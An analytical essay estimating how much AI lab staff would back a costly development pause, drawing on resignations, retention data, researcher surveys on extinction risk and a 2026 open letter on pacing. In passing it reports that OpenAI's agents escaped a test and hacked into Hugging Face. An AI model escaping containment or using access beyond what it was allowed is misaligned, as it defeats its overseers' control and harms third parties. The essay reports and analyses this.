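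Some of the safety staff who left would have left anyway. The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), which the venture capital firm SignalFire compiled from LinkedIn profiles, found that 67% of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years. At that rate, about 18% leave each year, so a group of 30 would lose five or six people. Kokotajlo's count of 14 is more than twice that. If people left independently of one another, the odds of so many leaving by chance would be well under 1%. But the departures were probably linked, because researchers often follow a team leader out, and closing a team pushes people to look elsewhere. The count also comes from one former employee, who had to judge who worked on AGI safety. Still, the figures would have to be badly wrong for safety staff to have left at the same rate as everyone else.

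The 14 were less than 2% of the 770 people OpenAI employed in late 2023, so even if all of them would have backed a costly pause, losing them hardly changed opinion across the company. But their departure nearly halved the group whose job was to notice when a model had become dangerous.

Other people who left may have held the same views but kept quiet. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI staff and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter objecting to such restrictions. OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher terms after the news site Vox reported on them. Anthropic also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and dropped them later in 2024. The run of critical resignations that year might therefore mean that more people were leaving over safety, or that more of those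 leaving felt free to say so.

### Commercial pressure at Anthropic

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Anthropic had largely escaped this kind of public rebuke until 2026. Earlier criticism came mostly from outsiders or early backers. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as the most capable model available. Some employees reply that holding back was the strategy for a time but never a commitment. Outsiders can't settle this because the conversations were private, but both sides agree that the company's practice changed.

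*Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted in February 2026 that the company struggled to balance safety with profits. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team the same month, warning that "the world is in peril". His farewell letter said that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. He described a pressure he felt at work but did not accuse colleagues of having stopped caring.

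### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in the best-known departure from the company. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In posts quoted at length in the Hindustan Times article *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while many at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

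If Coxon is right, Anthropic's staff are more worried than OpenAI's and no more willing to stop. He compares the two labs over the same few years, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he couldn't have seen whether its culture was changing.

Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Because he gave up that money, his sincerity is easier to believe than that of a candidate in a culture interview. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that pressure to race would eventually lead people to skip steps in overseeing the models, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing on. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told WIRED that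 colleagues at Anthropic talked of an "endgame" and "crunch time".

He mostly proposed a coordinated slowdown. He thought recent incidents had made pacing agreements between American labs more achievable, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged researchers to call for different conditions. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry altogether and did not call the labs' safety work fake.

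Coxon's case complicates the idea that Anthropic's newcomers care less about safety than its early staff. He joined in the spring of 2026, during the company's fastest hiring, and presumably passed the culture interview that every candidate has. He was so worried about AI that he gave up his shares, and he left within four months.

### The colleagues who stayed

Three safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger leads its alignment science team and works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who runs a team working on how to oversee AI models, wrote that "the more senior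 the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

Marks's remark, if accurate, is the closest thing to an insider's description of how opinion varies across a lab's staff. It would make sense if newer hires worry less, because the people with the most authority at a young company often arrived first. Other explanations fit equally well. Senior staff may see more of the unreleased models, or people who worry more may work harder at the problem and win promotion. Anthropic has also been recruiting experienced engineers, and a senior hire from another technology company may have spent less time with these arguments than a junior researcher who joined in 2022.

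Concern on this scale evidently doesn't make people leave. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The same argument leads a frightened employee to oppose a pause by her own lab alone. None of the three is reported to have asked Anthropic to stop while others continue.

Several people inside the labs would dispute that their company's commitment has declined. Hubinger said that Anthropic was "trying its best" and that he thought the risk from present models was low. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict. OpenAI answered the 2024 letter by saying it was proud of its record and welcomed debate. Hubinger's defence counts for more than the companies' statements, because companies can be expected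 to defend themselves and he made his while admitting something much more embarrassing.

Axios reporters say they talked to dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI for months and found them increasingly frightened. That suggests staff became more worried in 2026 regardless of when they joined, at least among the kind who talk to Axios. A lab could therefore have hired thousands of people less committed to safety while its researchers grew more alarmed.

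### How many people leave

Two datasets compare departures across the labs. SignalFire's 2025 report measures how many recruits stayed for two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the Anthropic recruits were hired between 2021 and early 2023. Zeki Data, a British company, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, and counts how many such people a lab hires for each one who leaves. Its figures are newer than SignalFire's and appear in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

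| Lab | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per leaver in research and engineering (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire invests in start-ups and publishes its reports partly to advertise its data. It warns that LinkedIn profiles may be inaccurate, and its figure for Meta covers the whole company because Meta's AI unit has no separate profile. Anthropic had about 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its sample must be small, and its two-point lead over DeepMind might amount to a couple of people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) makes a similar point about the short histories of Anthropic and OpenAI. High retention also doesn't necessarily mean that staff are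 content, since Fortune (2025) notes that labs have used strict non-compete agreements to keep researchers.

Zeki's ratios depend on growth as well as departures. If a lab's research staff grows by a proportion *g* in a year and it hires *r* people for each one who leaves, the number who leave is *g*/(*r* − 1) of the staff it started the year with. Zeki puts average annual growth since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Combining these with the 2025 ratios gives departures of about 7% a year at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. SignalFire's retention rates imply about 11% and 18%, so both methods give a considerably higher departure rate at OpenAI.

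Departures over the past year can't have greatly changed the share of Anthropic staff who would back a costly pause. If 7% of the nearly 2,000 people who worked there in September 2025 had left by the following September, that would be about 140 people. Even if all of them would have backed a costly pause, keeping them in place of 140 opponents would have raised support among the 5,300 staff by less than three percentage points. If 11% had left, the increase would have been about four points.

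Selective attrition could matter more at OpenAI because more people leave, but neither dataset records anyone's opinions. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) gives no new retention figures for the labs, though it finds that their staffing in sales, marketing and design is now much like that of big technology companies.

### Where they go

SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire doesn't explain whether it adjusted for company size. OpenAI had about two and a half times as many employees as Anthropic in late 2023, so if SignalFire only counted the people who moved, an OpenAI engineer was only about three times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer was to move to OpenAI.

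Suppose that one lab has 1,000 staff, 300 of whom would back a costly pause, and a second has 500, of whom 250 would. If 60 supporters move from the first lab to the second, support falls from 30% to about 26% at the first and rises from 50% to 55% at the second. Support across both labs stays at 550 people out of 1,500, or 37%, but a reporter covering only the first lab would describe a collapse in its safety culture, and one covering only the second would describe a company that attracts principled people.

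But an employee may support a pause at OpenAI because she would rather Anthropic led, then move to Anthropic and oppose a pause there for the same reason. If 30 of the 60 changed their answer in this way, support at the second lab would stay at 50% and support across both would drop to 35%, even though their beliefs about AI had not changed. Coxon's description of Anthropic as a place where people understand the danger and race anyway suggests this could be common.

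The worried researchers who have followed Leike from OpenAI are also too few to account for many of Anthropic's recruits. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on software careers, lists the companies Anthropic most often hires from as Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks, but not OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's newcomers came from ordinary technology companies.

Zeki reports where people went after leaving DeepMind, which is better evidence of their motives. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta would be an odd choice for people driven by fear of catastrophe. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving for cash offers and for shares in companies about to go public, and because of low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Some disliked the shift from open-ended science to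 improving and selling Gemini, Google's main AI model. One former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and suddenly had to build products.

These reasons for leaving affect the share of staff who support a pause in different ways. Someone who leaves because her lab is losing the race probably wouldn't have backed a pause, so her departure raises the share of supporters among those who remain. A scientist who resents commercial work might have welcomed a pause in product releases without worrying much about catastrophe. Few of the leavers Nolan describes resemble Leike or Coxon.

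According to Burleigh, Amodei said that Meta's offers in 2025 had drawn far fewer people from Anthropic than from other labs, and doubted that Meta was getting the most "mission aligned" ones. He called the episode a unifying moment for Anthropic. Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had left for Meta. Burleigh counts at least seven who had left OpenAI for Meta, and TechRepublic names two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic. These departures are too few to rank the two companies by the conviction of their staff, especially when nobody outside Meta knows how many people at each received an offer.

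Some people who leave a lab return with more power. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. He wrote that without better alignment he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A count of staff who left OpenAI over safety would include people like him as losses, though as a director he can do more about a pause than he could as an employee.

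### Which departures become news

Public resignations are a poor sample of departures. An employee who thinks her company is endangering the world has a reason to say so publicly, while one who leaves for better pay, or because he finds the lab too cautious, usually posts a polite farewell. Those who resign in protest also have to justify a large sacrifice to themselves, which may make their account of what went wrong harsher.

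Public attention to the resignations varies even more than the resignations do. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Leike's, which he calls nearly identical, drew 6.1 million. Sharma's reached roughly a million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had prepared an audience for Coxon by September 2026. Anyone judging the labs by headlines would conclude that much more had gone wrong at Anthropic that month than at OpenAI in May 2024, when OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team and then closed it.

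The problem is worse for small teams. At OpenAI's general turnover of about 18% a year, a ten-person safety team has roughly a one in four chance of losing three or more people in a year. If there were eight such teams across the industry, two would probably lose that many even if nobody's opinion about safety had changed, and a reporter could truthfully write that each had lost nearly a third of its staff.

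Silence can make staff seem less worried than they are. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Others who share his view may stay and say nothing, or leave under an agreement that stops them explaining why. Hubinger, Marks and Benton have spoken bluntly and kept their jobs at Anthropic, but all three work on safety, where colleagues expect such views. An engineer on a product team who agreed with Coxon would have had more reason to keep quiet.

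## What surveys show about researchers' views of risk

Surveys can reach people who would never resign in protest or post about their employer. But the large surveys of AI researchers draw their samples from lists of people who have published papers, most of whom work at universities. These surveys reach few employees of frontier labs and almost nobody in sales or support, where staff don't write papers. At Anthropic, this method would miss most of the roughly 2,330 non-technical staff and every engineer who doesn't publish.

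### Whom the surveys reached

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The project sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. About 10% answered, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from frontier labs, because the labs now publish less at these venues.

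A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a broader group of AI researchers in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers held in an online repository, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam's post for the research programme Responsible AI UK, reports on the same survey, so it isn't separate evidence.

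Two smaller studies looked more closely at the reasons for people's views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly NeurIPS authors and doctoral students. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, including some from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

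| Study | When people answered | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors, 77% at universities or research organisations |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 authors at six leading venues |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 people, about 16% in industry |
| *AI Researchers' Perspectives* | August–September 2025 | 25 researchers at labs and universities |
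| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers |

Only the Cybernews poll came after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Axios, staff at the labs grew more frightened. The older surveys can't show how much those events changed anyone's views.

### The 10% median

AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 round the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that the least worried quarter put the chance at 1% or less, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

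In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, the median was 5%. A small shift in opinion could have produced the doubling in one year, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them choose 10% or above. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents had already chosen 10% or above, depending on the question.

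The people who answered also changed. About 15% of those invited took part in 2023, and 10% in 2024. If the less worried researchers stopped replying, the median could have risen without anyone becoming more worried.

Respondents in 2023 broadly agreed that research on reducing AI risks should get more priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

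### The 3% answer

The UCL team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, placing an answer in up to three if it covered several topics. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk, meaning that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

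The 3.4% for existential risk excludes the closely related categories of alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these brings the total to 12%, which would put fears about powerful AI in general slightly above malicious use. The true total is probably lower, because one answer could fall into several categories. Even 12% would be a minority, and 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Only 1.6% of answers concerned the speed of development, while 1.0% expressed the opposite worry, that progress might stall.

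Karanam reports that the proportion naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in academia. This is weak evidence about frontier labs, because "industry" includes both OpenAI researchers and people who build image recognition for a car-parts firm. If 3.4% of the respondents outside universities named existential risk, that is only about 30 people, spread across many companies and public bodies. Lab staff could be several times as likely as others to name it without changing the industry figure much.

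Other answers differed by employer. People at companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI, and 7% of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% at universities. Working for a company that sells AI may shape these views, or researchers who already hold them may be more likely to take such jobs.

### Why the two surveys give such different pictures

The same researcher could give a 10% chance of extinction in one survey and write "misinformation" in the other. False news stories are already spreading, whereas researchers may consider an AI takeover only when asked about it. Similarly, a person asked what worries her most about her health may mention her bad back because it hurts today, even if she would put her chance of dying of heart disease at 20%.

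Asking experts to choose from a list of risks gives a result somewhere between the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who chose their three greatest concerns for the next five years from a list of 24 risks. About 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, and 22% chose dangerous capabilities. Choosing at random would give each risk 12.5%. The experts didn't have to think of the risks themselves, but they could choose only three.

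The two surveys can also reveal different things about a lab. An open question gives some idea of who would raise the danger of extinction unprompted, perhaps in a planning meeting. Asking for a probability is closer to what happens after a colleague has raised it and everyone has to respond. Many employees might take the danger seriously once somebody mentioned it, but the subject might never come up if each waited for somebody else to raise it.

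#### The dispute over AI Impacts' question

The size of AI Impacts' figures led to an argument about whether they were a product of its method. Scientific American published *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* after headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking them for a probability hides their uncertainty. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

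Some critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Half of the respondents got a question about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

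Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and only 10% said it had been a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Activists keen to register their alarm therefore can't explain the result.

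This is a better response to the complaint about who took part than to the complaint about what the numbers mean. Respondents who couldn't remember thinking about the subject gave the same median as respondents overall, as one would expect if researchers write 5% when they have no considered view and don't want to rule something out. The FAQ acknowledges the concern that people unused to probabilities may write 5% when they mean something much smaller. These explanations are less convincing for the 26% of respondents in the latest round who put the chance at a quarter or more.

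Wording clearly affects forecasts in this survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations would be automatable, the even-odds date was 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. The extinction question also combines two outcomes, so someone who fears permanent rule by a few people with powerful AI might give a high probability while thinking extinction very unlikely.

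Asking researchers for the probability of an AI catastrophe and averaging their answers leaves out those who think nobody can estimate it. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises an enquiry by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet among 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at between 60% and 80%. Others thought it low, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it.

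The UCL survey also had a low response rate. Grace puts it at 4% and O'Donovan and colleagues at 7.6%, but the higher figure counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 replies O'Donovan and colleagues analysed represent 4.3% of the people they invited. That is a lower rate than in any of AI Impacts' rounds, although the 1,580 people in AI Impacts' latest analysis represent only 8% of the addresses it wrote to.

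### Why researchers disagree

Field looked for the beliefs behind researchers' estimates and found two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that its users could control. They tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. Field also asked when people should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists, with options ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". People who saw AI as a tool wanted it built sooner.

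The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

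A lab could teach its newcomers these ideas, and Anthropic's new staff could learn a lot about them from colleagues in their first month, but the evidence that this would make them more worried is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey. They know the terms and worry about the risks because of their profession, which would create a correlation even if learning the terms never changed anyone's mind. AI Impacts also found that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median estimate, which counts against the idea that worry depends mostly on exposure.

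Field tested whether reading could change respondents' views by giving each of them one of four short texts. These included a summary of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned, though the changes were too small to rule out chance. A single reading influences people much less than years among worried colleagues or watching a model break out of a test, but a lab that relies on a talk and a reading list to pass on its founders' fears may still not change many minds.

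Industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale compared with 3.27. They were also less likely to think that safety work wastes time. The industry averages seem to come from only 14 people, since the published percentages fit a total of 86 respondents who stated their occupation. Still, a lab's engineers could plausibly value safety work while doubting the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

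In the interviews with 25 researchers, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than frontier-lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Lab researchers may know more, because they use unreleased models, or they may have joined labs because they already expected rapid progress. Either way, lab staff may expect more from AI than the university researchers who dominate the big surveys, and so fear it more. Some interviewees also explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

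### Why fear of AI doesn't predict support for a pause

According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, Dario Amodei has put the chance that things will go "really, really badly" at 25%. That is well above the median in AI Impacts' survey, yet he runs a frontier lab and calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, still works for him.

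The UCL survey shows a similar pattern. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The first group was also much more likely to agree that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". The people in that group who worry about these risks may not be the ones who want fast development, since 95% of the group named some other main worry. But believing that advanced AI is inevitable could lead to both attitudes, because it makes the danger seem real and stopping seem pointless.

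The engineer who opposed a pause by her own lab alone can show why a higher estimate of risk needn't change her mind. She put the overall risk of disaster at 15%, and a lone pause would lower it only if the rival was likely enough to stop too. Now suppose that one colleague thinks every danger in her reckoning is a third as great as she does, and another thinks each is three times as great. For each of them, the overall risk after their lab pauses would be:

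| Risk with no pause | Risk if the rival is 10% likely to follow | Risk if the rival is 50% likely to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| 15% | 17.0% | 12.8% |
| 45% | 50.9% | 38.3% |

All three should oppose the pause if they think the rival is unlikely to follow, and welcome it if they think the chances are even. A pause starts to reduce the danger when the rival has about a 29% chance of following. This threshold is the same for all three because multiplying every risk by the same number doesn't change which option is safer. A higher risk does make the choice matter more, so an employee who expects the rival to carry on has more reason to oppose a lone pause if she puts the risk at 45% than if she puts it at 5%.

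The level of risk matters once the pause costs money. Suppose each of the three would give up a tenth of her shares to reduce the risk of disaster by one percentage point. If the rival is 50% likely to pause too, the one with the lowest estimate of risk would accept losing about 7.5% of her shares, and the one with the highest would accept losing about 67.5%. So among people who wanted a pause and agreed about rivals, those who estimated a higher risk would support a more expensive pause. A survey with questions only about risk would mix these people with others whose fear leads them to oppose a pause.

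Real employees have other reasons for their answers. Someone who puts the risk near zero has little reason to give up anything, so people may rarely support a pause that requires sacrifice unless they think the risk is high. A high estimate alone isn't enough, though. Some people think it is wrong to take part in a dangerous project, whatever a rival does. Others expect great benefits from AI and think a delay would lead to deaths. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

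Playtech reports that almost 40% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll thought development of the most advanced systems should slow. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so many who saw the danger didn't choose a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

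With about 100 respondents, chance alone could move a 40% result by nearly ten points in either direction. A general slowing of frontier development is also closer to a coordinated slowdown than to one lab stopping while its rivals continue, and university researchers wouldn't lose any shares because of it. Even if a lab's staff gave the same answer, that would set only a rough upper limit on support for a costly pause.

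### The survey that would settle the question

A decisive survey would need to ask the staff of named labs directly. It would draw its sample from the companies' employee lists, so that a salesperson had the same chance of taking part as a well-known researcher. It would record when each person joined and what their job is, in more detail than "technical" or "non-technical". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would all need to take part, since otherwise a worried employee's move from one to another would look like a change of opinion at both.

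The main question should describe one pause and the financial loss it would cause the respondent. It might read: "Your lab's tests show that a new model has a dangerous capability, and the safeguards aren't ready. Your lab could stop training and release for six months. Its main rival has not agreed to stop, and your shares would lose 30% of their value. Would you support stopping?" The researchers would randomly vary the loss, for example between 0%, 10%, 30% and 50%, and would tell half of the respondents that the rival had agreed to stop too. Comparing the eight versions would show how quickly support falls as the loss grows, and how much of the opposition depends on the rival not stopping. A separate question should ask how likely respondents think the rival is to follow if their lab stops.

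With 300 answers for each version, the margin of error on each would be about six percentage points. That requires 2,400 answers in total, or 45% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026. A high response rate would also reduce the uncertainty about the views of people who didn't reply. If 10% of the company's 5,300 employees replied and 60% of them backed the pause, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. If 80% replied and 60% of them backed it, the true share would be between 48% and 68%. AI Impacts pays respondents $50, which wouldn't persuade many people whose shares are worth millions, so the labs would probably have to give staff time during the working day and have managers encourage them to take part.

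Managers shouldn't see employees' survey answers. Anthropic already surveys its staff, but employees may hesitate to tell their employer that they want it to stop making money. In a small team, a job title and a joining date would be enough to identify someone, so an outside body should hold the data and publish results only for larger groups.

Researchers can also ask sensitive questions without learning any individual's answer. Half of the staff would see four harmless statements about work and report how many they agree with, but not which. The other half would see the same four plus "My lab should stop alone if its safeguards aren't ready". If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of staff would agree with the extra one. This method needs many more answers than a direct question for the same precision, but a large gap between the two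 results would show that people were hiding their views when asked directly.

Repeating the survey every year with the same people, and following those who leave, would show how many supporters stayed, joined, left or changed their minds, but not why they changed their minds. If someone who joined in 2024 has different views in 2026, the cause could be her two years at the lab or events in the wider world during that time. To separate the two, the researchers could put the same questions to similar people outside the labs, such as applicants who turned down an offer. If both groups' views shifted together after an accident, the accident would be the likely cause, whereas a shift only among employees would more likely come from their workplace or their shares.

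Even good answers would be about an imagined pause, and people who expect to make a sacrifice may not make it. A follow-up survey a year later could ask the same staff whether they had signed a letter, refused a task or sold their shares, and their answers could be compared with what they had said they would do.

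## What staff signed and did when slowing down was at issue

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement about slowing AI development. Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their training. Most signers gave up little by signing, and the stops whose length is public lasted only weeks. But lab employees in the second half of 2026 had real decisions to make or live with, while the researchers who answered the surveys were imagining a future.

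### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI research. Such tools might let outsiders check that a company had slowed down and hold its rivals to the same rules. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers didn't ask any company to slow down now.

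This is a weaker demand than a coordinated slowdown, and much weaker than a costly pause. An employee can want a way to slow down without wanting anyone to use it yet. The statement includes the usual argument against stopping alone, that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause".

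Some signers explained their views in comments, and akrolsmir (2026) saved 70 of these with the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier*, a post on the code-sharing site GitHub. An Anthropic engineer didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. An OpenAI employee who works on robotics didn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors advanced. A member of OpenAI's pretraining staff feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an "indefinite ban on AI development".

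A count of signatures does not distinguish between signatories as different as Dario Amodei, who calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks after signing and gave up his shares.

The organisers included the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They seem to have worded the letter to attract as many signatories as possible. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praises them for separating preparation from action and for writing "pace" where earlier campaigners wrote "pause". He thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity,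 thought the wording played down the issue. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

If Mowshowitz is right, most of what an outsider would like to know is how differently employees would respond to the two versions. The organisers could have measured this by sending Soares's wording to a random half of the employees and their own to the rest.

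### How many signed at each lab

Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 came from companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Nearly a quarter of the signers, 267, gave their employer but not their name. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the software developer and blogger Simon Willison.

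These counts mean little without the size of each workforce. The AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the signatures he found on the site that evening by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. The first four columns here show his results, as reproduced by Mowshowitz. The last column shows the same signatures divided by other headcounts.

| Lab | Signatures | LinkedIn headcount | Signature share | Share on other headcounts |
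|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 10.3% of 5,300 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4.4% of 8,000, or 7.8% of 4,500 |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | No comparable figure |

LinkedIn appears to greatly overcount OpenAI's staff. Its figure is about 30% above the 8,000 staff the company reportedly planned to reach by the end of the year. Contractors and former employees with old profiles may account for some of the excess. On Trask's figures, Anthropic employees were nearly three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees. With 5,300 staff at Anthropic and 4,500 at OpenAI, the ratio is only about 1.3.

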